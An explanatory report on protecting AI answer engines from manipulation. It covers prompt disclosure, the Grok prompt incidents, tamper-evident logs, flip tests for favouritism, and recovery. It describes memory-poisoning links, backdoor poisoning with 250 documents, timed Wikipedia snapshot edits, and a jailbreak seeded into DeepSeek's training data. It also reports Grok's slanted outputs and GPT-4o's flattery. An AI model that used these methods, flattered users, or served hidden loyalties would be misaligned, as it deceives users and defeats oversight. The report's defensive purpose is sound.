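| Sources and searches behind an answer | a trail back to a planted page | a list of sites worth imitating or renting | a way to check the answer |
| Log of changes | dates to compare with changes in the answers | a hint that a defence has changed | notice that the service has changed |
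| Records of attacks and enforcement | warnings about methods, and evidence of favouritism | news of which methods fail | a warning about answers they may have read |

Most users will never read a ranking formula or a change log, but they benefit when a journalist or researcher reads one and reports a problem. These documents can therefore be worth publishing even if only a few dozen people look at them.

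### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, the short piece of information that sets the cipher up for particular users, has to stay secret. Many people have to know a design, so it will probably leak, and replacing it everywhere is slow and expensive, while changing a key takes a moment. A public design also lets friendly experts find its faults before an enemy does.

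The usual objection to publishing ranking formulas and detection signals on the same grounds is that a signal is much harder to replace than a key. A new key is a random number that works as well as the old one. A detection signal relies on some difference between manipulators and honest publishers, and the number of such differences is limited. If a service reveals that it looks for accounts that post about the same client within a day of each other, an agency can space its posts two days apart. The service then has to find another habit of manipulators and check that honest publishers don't share it.

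Suppose that finding and testing a new signal costs R and that the signal lasts T months before attackers adapt. Keeping one working signal then costs 12R/T a year. As an invented example, let R be $200,000, and let a signal last twelve months if secret and one month if published. The annual cost is then $200,000 with secrecy and $2.4 million without it. If GEO firms can work out the secret signal in two months by probing the service, the annual cost with secrecy rises to $1.2 million, and the saving from secrecy falls from $2.2 million to $1.2 million. For a key, R is close to zero, so even frequent replacement adds little expense.

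Some defences can follow Kerckhoffs's principle by relying on a secret that is very easy to replace. In X's sampling check and in randomly chosen tests, the random choice serves as the key. Other services have combined openness with secrecy. The discussion site Reddit published its code but withheld a small part that disguised vote counts, so that spam programs couldn't use the code against it, according to a 2014 paper quoted in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019).

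### When disclosure leads to gaming

Operators often defend secrecy by saying that people would game the rules. Cofone and Strandburg, who are legal scholars, argue that this happens much less often than operators claim. By gaming they mean strategic behaviour that wins an undeserved result. For disclosure to cause it, several things have to be true together:

1. The rule relies on features only loosely tied to the quality it is meant to measure.
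2. People can change those features for less than the result is worth to them.
3. The disclosure shows them which combination of changes would work.
4. They couldn't have guessed as much without it.
5. The change doesn't make them deserve the result.

Publishing the criteria for a decision doesn't always let people game them. A short job applicant can't grow taller after learning that an employer prefers tall people. A borrower who learns that lenders reward prompt payment may start paying on time, which makes them a better risk. Canadian banks publish the measures they use for mortgages, such as income and liquid assets, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming of them.

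Most of Cofone and Strandburg's examples concern individuals who want a loan, a job or release from jail. A commercial promoter meets the conditions for gaming much more easily. A borrower has one credit history, while a promoter can publish hundreds of pages and keep using whichever kind works. Cofone and Strandburg also expect people to have trouble falsifying the data a system reads, because a careful decision-maker gets it from third parties. An answer engine, however, reads pages that the promoter wrote. The fear of gaming is therefore more reasonable for answer engines than in their cases, at least for features of a page's text.

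*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) lists four possible responses besides secrecy: collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it quickly, and relying on features that are harder to alter. The last is difficult on the web. For example, a promoter can get around even a check on a site's age by buying or renting an old site.

Bambauer and Zarsky add that gaming a system affects groups unevenly, because some are less able or willing to do it. Secrecy can widen that gap, because a GEO firm can afford to infer a hidden rule and a small honest publisher probably can't.

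Cofone and Strandburg suggest a compromise in which a decision-maker names the features it uses but not their weights. This protects a service only for a while, because a promoter can work out the weights by testing pages. If a page's score is a weighted sum of k features and the promoter can see the score, k + 1 well-chosen pages are enough. An answer engine normally shows only whether it cited a page, so the promoter needs more tests and gets less precise estimates of the weights.

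### Publishing errors instead of the rule

Secrecy can also hide poor or self-serving work by the operator. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat whoever designs or runs a decision system as an agent of the public, with interests of its own. An agent that has done careless or biased work has a reason to exaggerate the danger that people would game the system if it were disclosed. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want courts and regulators to test such claims instead of accepting them.

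Their first demand is for an error profile, which records how often a system goes wrong in each direction and for which groups. Suppose a spam filter checks 10,000 pages, of which 1,000 are manipulative. It catches 800 of those and wrongly removes 180 of the 9,000 honest pages, or 2%. That rate may differ greatly between groups. If large publishers have 5,000 of the honest pages and lose 20, their error rate is 0.4%, while small publishers lose 160 of their 4,000, or 4%. The operator should have to explain this tenfold difference. Publishing these figures teaches a promoter nothing about how to write a page that passes the filter.

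The 2026 article argues that an operator can estimate its error rate from a sample and publish the method, in reply to the objection that the true rate is unknown because nobody has labelled every page correctly. If an operator can't produce any estimate for an important system, that is some evidence that it doesn't run the system carefully.

How much to disclose depends on the system's quality. The article favours nearly full disclosure of a very accurate system, because such systems are usually hard to game, and of a very poor one, because there is little accuracy to lose. Systems in between are a harder case, and the article accepts that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best available. The argument about poor systems seems too strong for a service under persistent attack. A crude filter that stops only a third of spam still makes spamming more expensive, and publishing how it works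 could remove even that benefit.

The ranking formula may also be the wrong thing to ask for. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) argues that a list of variables and weights is not enough without information about the training data. The contents of an answer engine's index matter for the same reason, since a fair formula can't select a page that the operator has left out.

### What happened to Grok's instructions

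Openness matters most when the attacker works for the operator or owns it. xAI's record gives some idea of what publication achieves, because the company has published more of its system prompts than most competitors and Grok has had several incidents involving its prompts.

In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI let users see the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had acted without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

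In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which is how users discovered the problem. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. According to the statement printed by VentureBeat, someone had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how one person had got such access or why nobody noticed at first.

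The July incident tested those promises. Over the holiday weekend, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) confirms that the instruction was in the public prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction on 8 July.

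xAI later blamed old instructions rather than the public prompt, which had seemed to explain everything. It said that a code change late on 7 July had accidentally brought them back. They included a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and others telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The software developer Simon Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, first suspected the published line. He then found that the line about offending people had never appeared in xAI's published prompts, so anyone who relied on those prompts would have studied the wrong text.

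xAI therefore kept its first promise only in part. As for the second, a review limited to prompt files could easily have missed a change that came in through other code. The third is harder to judge. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* says that the change was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, while xAI says that it noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. A monitoring team may have shortened the incident, but it left the bot running for hours.

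In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, because publishing by hand wasn't reliable. He had also seen a report that the most expensive version of Grok was hiding its prompt. He later added that this might be a display fault, which users had no way to check.

In July, Grok 4 also sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. No line in the prompt caused this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for its maker's. Users discovered the behavior because Grok displayed its searches. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and published that change, as promised. In November, however, Grok 4.1 was telling users that Musk outdid elite athletes and was a greater thinker than Einstein,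 according to VentureBeat (2025).

Other companies differed in how much of their system prompts they published. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison from the same month, found that xAI regularly released full prompts and that Anthropic published prompts for its Claude apps and had promised to log changes. Anthropic left out the descriptions of the model's tools, and its updates did not cover access through the developer interface. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models.

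A service can also run many prompts at once. 404 Media found that Grok's website exposed the instructions for a set of personas, including one meant to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. A user of that persona would learn very little from a published prompt for the main chatbot.

### Loyalties that a prompt can't show

A hidden loyalty is a tendency, covertly trained into a model, to favour some party. Suppose an operator fine-tunes its model on thousands of sample answers that treat the owner's other companies leniently, then publishes a system prompt telling the model to be fair to everyone. The published prompt is genuine and complete, but the answers are still slanted because the fine-tuning changed the model's weights.

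Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three levels. A model with a systematic bias always leans the same way. A model with a backdoor behaves badly only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. At the most advanced level, which they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, the model works out for itself how to serve the attacker in different situations. They judged that current models could not do this but might soon be able to.

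A constant bias is the easiest to find, because testers can ask many questions on political subjects and see which way the answers lean. A bias that appears only in response to a trigger is much harder to find with random tests. If one question in 100,000 sets it off, an audit of 10,000 random questions has less than a 10% chance of producing even one slanted answer.

Publishing the training data would not guarantee that outsiders could detect a backdoor either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another, a model generalized from its training data to learn both a trigger and the behaviour it set off, although neither appeared in that data.

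They think nation-states are the most likely attackers but single out executives for special scrutiny. A chief executive can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would investigate. So an internal rule requiring two engineers to approve each change helps less against the owner, who may be able to dismiss them both.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

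Public logs give the web a partial defense against dishonest insiders. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from one of many approved companies. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, in which companies record certificates in public logs so that a site's owner can spot one it never requested.

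An AI service could record its prompts, rules and model versions the same way:

1. The operator saves a new prompt as a file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The log combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. With entries A, B, C and D, it combines the hashes of A and B into h_AB and those of C and D into h_CD. It then combines h_AB and h_CD into a single hash called the root.
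3. The log's keeper signs the root with the date and the number of entries, and publishes it. Outsiders save copies.
4. To prove that C is in the log, the keeper hands over the hash of D and h_AB. Anyone who has C can then recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. In a log of a million entries, this takes only 20 extra hashes.
5. As the log grows, the keeper also proves that each new root contains all the old entries unchanged. If it has altered B, this proof fails against any saved root.
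6. Outsiders compare the roots they have received, which exposes a keeper who shows one log to auditors and another to the public.

The log is tamper-evident, meaning its keeper can still alter the records but can't hide the change from anyone who saved an earlier root.

A browser receives the certificate itself and can refuse it if there is no proof that a log has accepted it. A chatbot's user can't make a similar check on a prompt, because the user receives only an answer and can't tell which prompt or weights produced it.

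| Logged item | What the log can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | the operator recorded this text by this date and hasn't changed the record | that the model received this text and no other instructions |
| Index and ranking rules | a rule revealed later is the one the operator recorded earlier | that staff made no exceptions by hand |
| Model version | the weights an auditor tested match the recorded ones | that the service runs those weights, or that they contain no hidden loyalty |

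A log would not have revealed Grok's old instructions in July if xAI had entered only the prompts it put on GitHub. Closing that gap would require the software that starts the service to refuse any prompt, rule or model without a log entry, and an outsider to check that software. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and checksums (a similar kind of fingerprint) to stop anyone swapping an approved model for a poisoned one. Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests on Apple's own servers. Apple publishes the server software in a log, and a user's device sends data only to a server whose hardware certifies that it is running a logged version. This would be harder for an answer engine because its index changes constantly, but its operator could do it for prompts and weights.

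The log also makes delayed disclosure verifiable. An operator can record only the hash of a detection rule today and publish the rule six months later. Outsiders can then recompute the hash to see whether the operator changed the rule in the meantime. The hashed file should include a long random number. Without it, an attacker who suspects that the rule contains a threshold between 1 and 100 could hash all hundred versions and find the match.

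Recording changes to a service may not reveal that a safeguard has stopped. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia xAI launched in October 2025, uses a language model to draft and maintain its entries. In August 2026, DiResta and Robertson reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that it had stopped reviewing edits that April without telling anyone. A log of prompts might have shown nothing unusual, but a daily count of reviewed edits would have dropped to zero. A service should therefore log routine activity, such as reviews, as well as changes.

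### Testing for favouritism

Outsiders can test a service for slant without access to the prompt or the weights. In a flip test, they ask the same question twice and change only the party it names. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes swapping the organisation, ideology or client in otherwise identical scenarios to see whether a model favours its maker.

For example, testers could invent a report about pollution from a data centre, attribute the data centre to xAI in one version and to OpenAI in the other, and ask the model how serious the findings are. Suppose they do this with 200 scenarios and the two answers are equally severe in 150. If the model has no preference, the other 50 should split about evenly. If 35 of them go easier on the operator, chance is a poor explanation, because an even-handed model would favour the operator in 35 or more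 of the 50 only about 0.3% of the time.

Invented scenarios matter because real companies have different records, and a model may be right to judge them differently. But an invented scenario can miss a bias that depends on real events. Flip tests also work only for the parties someone thinks to swap. A test that compares xAI with OpenAI would not reveal loyalty to a government or an advertiser.

An operator that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them. The Volkswagen emissions fraud, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a warning about executives, was similar. The cars' software recognised when a test was running and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time. Testers could publish the kinds of question they ask, with a few examples, and send the actual questions from ordinary accounts among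 normal traffic. They could also write new questions for each round, because a question is no longer secret once the operator has received it.

Changing the questions makes results harder to compare from year to year. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating some old questions. If a model does well on the old questions and badly on new ones of the same kind, the operator may have trained it for the test. Testers could also ask the same questions just before and after each logged change, which would connect a new slant to a particular prompt or model.

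In a 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg recommend that independent auditors examine anything that has to stay secret, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish their conclusions. An auditor could read the full prompt on the running system, see who approved each change and compare the model's hash with the log. Cofone and Strandburg warn that auditors have interests too, especially if the audited company pays them. They also propose phased disclosure, in which a suspicious result at one stage entitles outsiders to more detail at the next. For instance, a tenfold difference in error rates could give an auditor the right to inspect the filter.

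Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives a reason to set up an inspectable record early. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that passes for a neutral guide to the truth, and once people trust it, it may steer them away from competing tools. People can use the record to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust.

### What to publish, delay and keep secret

A service should immediately publish its general policies, its error profile, and the sources and searches behind each answer. Attackers can already learn most of this by using the service. It should also publish the system prompt for every version and persona, automatically and in full, except for short passages that describe defences against prompt injection. Attackers can often extract prompts anyway, and the February incident showed that ordinary users can catch a slanted line in a prompt they can read. The service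 should also immediately publish the log's signed roots and the enforcement totals, with the totals broken down by language and type of publisher.

How much of a ranking formula should be public depends on what it ranks. A formula that counts people's votes can be public, as in Community Notes. For web pages, the service should name the main features but give the exact weights only to auditors, because promoters could easily change pages to match published weights.

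The operator can delay publishing details of an attack, such as a red team's findings, until the flaw is repaired, and details of a detection signal until the service has retired it. The operator should record a hash of the withheld material at the start and fix the publication date in advance, or a temporary secret may become permanent. Auditors need to see the material immediately, because revealing a slanted rule six months after an election is too late to help voters.

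An operator should not make public its current detection signals and thresholds, the random choices behind its tests and samples, or the identities of people who report abuse. Auditors should still be able to inspect the signals and thresholds, because otherwise an operator could hide a favour to its owner by calling it a detection signal.

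## How fast can a service find a manipulation and undo it?

Some attacks will get past every defence, and the damage then depends on how long they last. To recover, a service has to detect the manipulation, contain it so that it reaches nobody else, remove its cause, and correct what people were told. Recoverability is how quickly and completely a service can do this.

### Where the hours go

Suppose a false answer reaches 1,000 readers an hour. If the service takes ten days to detect it and one hour to remove it, 241,000 people read it. If detection takes one hour and removal takes ten hours, 11,000 people do. Saving an hour in either step spares 1,000 readers and, in the attack-cost model, costs the attacker the same income, but there are usually far more hours to save in detection.

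A service can contain a false answer before it understands the cause, for example by showing ordinary links for that question instead of an AI answer. Suppose 1,000 people read the false answer each hour. The service detects the problem after one hour, switches off the answer an hour later, and needs two days from detection to find all the planted pages. Switching off the answer early means 2,000 people read it, rather than the 49,000 who would have if the service had left it up until it found all the pages.

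Correction can't make up for slow detection. If notices reach 60% of readers and half of those accept the correction, 30% of readers will stop believing the false answer. That would leave 168,700 people still believing it after the ten-day attack, compared with 7,700 after the faster response.

Services learn of many errors through complaints. If one affected reader in 5,000 reports a false answer, the first report comes after 5,000 readers on average. That takes five hours at 1,000 readers an hour and about three weeks at ten an hour. The less popular answer stays wrong for much longer but misleads the same number of people, on average, before anyone complains. To reduce that number, the service has to make errors easier to notice and report, or find them itself by regularly checking its answers to questions that attackers are likely to target.

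### Removing a page, and cleaning an index

A planted page is the easiest manipulation to undo. The service blocks the page's address, and the next answer no longer draws on it. If the service stores answers to common questions to save money, it also has to delete those answers. It then asks the question again in several wordings, because a copy of the page on another site may have replaced it. Searching for near-identical titles would miss most of a network like the Chinese one.

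An index takes longer to clean because one network's pages may rank for thousands of questions. The service has to find the other pages from the same accounts and check which answers used them. It also has to stop its crawler, the program that collects pages, from adding them again. A small service that rents its index from another company can filter the results it receives but can't clean the index.

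Wen and colleagues recommend measuring how long a promoted product stays in answers, which GEO firms already track for their clients. A service could use the same measure to check its repairs. If a brand is still in the answers a month after the service removed its planted pages, either the service missed some of them or the brand has honest support.

### Instructions planted in a user's memory

Many assistants store facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies planting entries of their own in this memory, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. The method needs one click:

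1. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which is really a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in.
2. The request asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
3. If the assistant stores that instruction, it treats it as the user's own preference and may favour the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else.

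Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in 60 days of links from email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Free software for making the buttons had spread the method.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. So nobody knows how many memories hold such an entry.

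A planted memory is simple to remove if the user knows about it. Most assistants have a settings page where users can see and delete stored memories. But a user who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to look. An operator also can't fix the problem for everyone by blocking one web page, because each affected user has a separate copy of the memory.

To find employees who clicked such links, a company's security staff can search its records for words like "remember" and "trusted source". Microsoft's own tool searches back 30 days at most, so it will miss a click from six weeks ago, even though the memory it created may still be there. An attacker can also evade the search by using other words. Operators could make the repair much easier by storing the date and origin of each memory. They could then find every entry that came from the same link and ask the affected users whether to delete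 it.

### Restoring a system prompt

Replacing a system prompt with an earlier version takes minutes if the operator has kept one. Recovering from a bad prompt is still harder than recovering from a bad page, because whoever changed the prompt may also control the repair. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists preventing a rollback among the attacks open to an insider. At least one person who can't edit the prompt should therefore be able to restore the last approved version.

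The operator also has to know what text the model receives. xAI's July 2025 incident came from old instructions that a code change had brought back, so restoring the published prompt alone would not have removed them. A tamper-evident log can supply a trustworthy earlier version of the prompt, but the operator must still check that the running service uses it.

### What 250 documents can do to a model

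The weights are the hardest part to repair. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document had some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments.

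With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and to write normally without it. The attack failed when only 100 documents were used. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but the attack still worked.

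This backdoor is very different from a changed belief. The trigger phrase was rare, so nothing in the clean text taught the model to respond to it in any other way. Someone who wants a model to say that a brand of liver tablet works has to compete with honest text about liver tablets, and will probably need more documents if there is more honest text. The experiment did not test this, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poison. An invented product may be more like the trigger phrase, since no honest text about it exists.

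The experiment also stopped before the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive in a finished product. Earlier studies that Souly and colleagues cite are inconclusive. In one, a similar backdoor survived later training in models of up to seven billion weights. In another, backdoors survived more often in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pre-training.

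At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone and without access to DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories that the company later used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards with that text.

### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

An attacker also has to get the poisoned text into a training set. AI developers normally download Wikipedia as a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia made on a fixed date. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but if a false sentence is in an article when the snapshot is made, it stays in that copy even if an editor deletes it from the live article five minutes later.

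*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how to time such an edit. English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. The researchers could therefore use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach most articles, to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, so many edits timed this way could enter the snapshot before being reverted.

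The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, to avoid harming Wikipedia, and they expected blocks and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. However, a few hundred documents would be a tiny fraction of that 6.5%.

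Their main remedy was to hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Of the edits that English Wikipedia's editors eventually reversed, they reversed about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth.

Wikipedia's snapshots have changed since then. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped making the mid-month copy, according to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It also began replacing some of the old files with exports built from a stored table of revisions, as described in its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. The widely used file of current articles still comes from the old system. The stated aim was reliability, and neither project page mentions timed edits. An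 attacker now has one snapshot a month to target instead of two, but a successful edit stays in the newest copy for longer.

Developers can also get a warning with each article. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's service for large users of its data, estimates how likely editors are to reverse the latest edit and supplies the record of the editor who made it. Its home page lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity among the companies that trust it. Because the score predicts only whether an edit will be reversed, honest edits can also score high. In the service's own example, an experienced editor's attempt to simplify a table in the article on the 2024 Olympics has a 72% estimated chance of reversal. A developer that dropped every high-scoring edit would lose honest work, so it would do better to wait a few days and check the article again.

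### Retraining and unlearning

Deleting poisoned documents does not remove their effect from a model that has already learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without them, which is slow and very expensive for a large model. It also works only if the developer can identify the documents. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what went into each training run and where it came from.

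Most developers save copies of a model during training, but going back to a copy from before the poisoning may mean repeating almost all of the training. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the data, the first will appear on average after only 0.4% of the training. Any copy saved after that point has been trained on at least one poisoned document, although it may not yet have learned the backdoor.

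Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining the model from scratch, typically by training it a little more in a way that counteracts those examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several such methods that had worked in other settings. The methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget.

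More training on clean text may weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model of 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Clean training slowly weakened it. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they had too few cases to explain why. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether the backdoor is gone.

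A developer who knows the trigger can contain the problem at once by blocking any input that includes it. Otherwise, the quickest remedy is usually to go back to an earlier model.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. No attacker was involved, but the withdrawal shows how long a rollback can take on a very large service. OpenAI's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

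| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | released the update | – |
| 27 April | concluded that the model was not behaving as intended | detect |
| late on 27 April | changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery | contain |
| 28 April | began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours | remove |
| 29 April and 2 May | published explanations | correct |

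Detecting the problem took two to three days, longer than the rollback. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It had no test specifically for flattery.

The cause also matters for deliberate attacks. OpenAI said the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Hillel and colleagues used the same kind of vote to plant false facts. Millions of users could see that the model had become too flattering, but a model that favoured one brand of bicycle might go unnoticed for months.

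The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the previous model and considered it sound. A developer that discovers a backdoor may not have a sound version to return to, since several generations of models may have learned from the same poisoned text. Restoring an old model can also bring back faults that its successor had fixed, including vulnerability to prompt injection, so the developer should run its security tests on the old version first.

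### What Wikipedia shows about reversal

Wikipedia has better data on reversal than any AI service. It keeps nearly every version of every article, with the time of each edit and the editor's username or IP address. Anyone can compare two versions and restore the earlier one, usually with less effort than it took to do the damage.

| What researchers measured | How long reversal took |
|---|---|
| Vandalism, in a study reported in 2009 | median of 4 minutes |
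| Reversed edits on English Wikipedia, January 2021 to June 2022 | about 50% within 5 minutes, 90% within a day |
| Reversed edits on all Wikimedia sites, up to March 2026 | 55% within 48 hours, 13% after more than a year |
| Hoax articles, in a study published in 2016 | about 90% within a day, about 1% after more than a year |

The 2009 figure comes from Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2009), which describes two ways that vandalism is found. Volunteers who watch the list of recent changes catch most blatant vandalism within seconds. The rest stays until an ordinary reader or editor comes across it, which can take much longer. User reports give an answer engine something like the second process, but it has no public list of recent answers for volunteers to watch.

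Automation makes reversal much faster. ClueBot NG, a program that finds and reverses vandalism, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as a natural experiment and found that the time to reverse a bad edit almost doubled while the program was down. Human volunteers eventually reversed the edits that the program would have caught, so they served as a slower backup. A service that replaced its reviewers with software would have no such backup when the software failed.

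The figures for all Wikimedia sites come from a query posted by xcollazo (2026) in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, a technical note on how far back the sites' data systems should look for reversals. The query covers 467 million edits and every kind of reversal, including disputes between honest editors. Across all the sites, 35% of reversals came in a later month than the original edit. Most of those edits would have been in at least one snapshot made at the start of a month. On 30 small Wiktionaries (Wikimedia's dictionary sites), the share was more than 95%, which looks more like routine maintenance than the reversal of vandalism.

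Hoaxes are closer to planted pages, because their authors want them to look genuine. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied more than 20,000 Wikipedia hoaxes and found that most had negligible impact. A few lasted for years, and other websites cited them. An answer engine that retrieved one of those websites could repeat the hoax after Wikipedia had deleted it.

All these measurements leave out manipulation that nobody has found, so the true times are longer. The bias is worst for recent years. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) used a smaller list of hoaxes that had got past the check on new pages, and most of them dated from 2005 to 2007. Hoaxes may have become rarer since then, but some newer ones may not have been found yet.

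### People who have already read the answer

Readers can keep relying on a false claim after a service corrects the page. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave volunteers a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many volunteers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction. The effect was weaker when the correction included another explanation for the fire, such as evidence of arson.

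Telling users only that "an earlier answer was wrong" is a weak correction. It would be better to explain what the evidence shows and how the mistake arose. For example, a correction about liver tablets could say that no independent test supports them and that the manufacturer paid for the pages that recommended them.

The service also has to find the people it misled. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, and Wikipedia editors can fix the one page that everyone reads. A chatbot gives each person a separate answer, often in different words, so there is no public page to correct. Unless the service recorded which sources it used for each answer, it can't tell who received the false claim.

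Such records reveal what people asked about their health, money and politics, so keeping them for ever would be dangerous. But a service that deletes them early may be unable to identify everyone who needs a correction. With steady traffic, a service that kept records for 30 days could identify only about 15% of the people reached by a 196-day campaign like those in the Chinese network. One compromise is to delete the text of questions early and keep only the account, the date and the sources for longer. Even a list of sources can be revealing, so users should be able to delete it.

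A service shouldn't notify users of every small error, or they will stop reading the notices. It could reserve direct messages for answers that might affect someone's health, savings or vote, and put other corrections in the conversation where the error occurred. It usually can't contact users without an account, so the best available substitute for them is a public list of corrected answers.

### Attackers can use removal too

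A tool that removes false content quickly can also remove true content quickly. Shadow of Ezra's followers got an accurate Community Note removed by voting it down. Search engines have had the same problem with copyright complaints. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, Google accused a group of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to get competitors' pages removed from its search results.

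Carlini and colleagues would let only trusted moderators change a Wikipedia snapshot during their proposed waiting period, because if anyone could change it, an attacker could delete true statements. Relying on moderators is not a complete answer, since the people who captured the Croatian edition were its administrators.

A service can reduce the danger by requiring less evidence for temporary measures than for permanent ones. A credible report might be enough for the service to stop using a page as the only support for an answer while a reviewer looks at it. Removing the page from the index would require a finding checked by someone outside the reporting party. The temporary measure should lapse after a day or so unless a reviewer renews it, and the publisher should get a notice and a quick appeal.

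Even a one-day delay in undoing a manipulation can be too long. Suppose a local newspaper reports a candidate's fraud two days before a vote, and the candidate's supporters flag the story as planted. If the service hides the story for 24 hours, the supporters get most of what they wanted. For news and politics, the service should normally keep a disputed story visible and label it as it would any unconfirmed report. It should hide the story at once only when there is strong evidence of fabrication or a danger to life. Some planted stories will therefore stay up longer than under a stricter rule.

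### What has to exist before an attack

A service has to build most of its recovery tools before an incident. Natanzi and Tang list missing rollback and weak monitoring among the common weaknesses of working AI systems.

| Preparation | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Saved versions of prompts, ranking rules, indexes and models | returning to a state from before the attack |
| Records of which sources fed which answers | finding every answer that used a planted page, and the people who read it |
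| The origin and date of each stored memory | deleting all the entries from one campaign |
| Records of what went into each training run | retraining without the poisoned documents |
| A switch that turns off AI answers for one subject | containing the damage while staff look for the cause |
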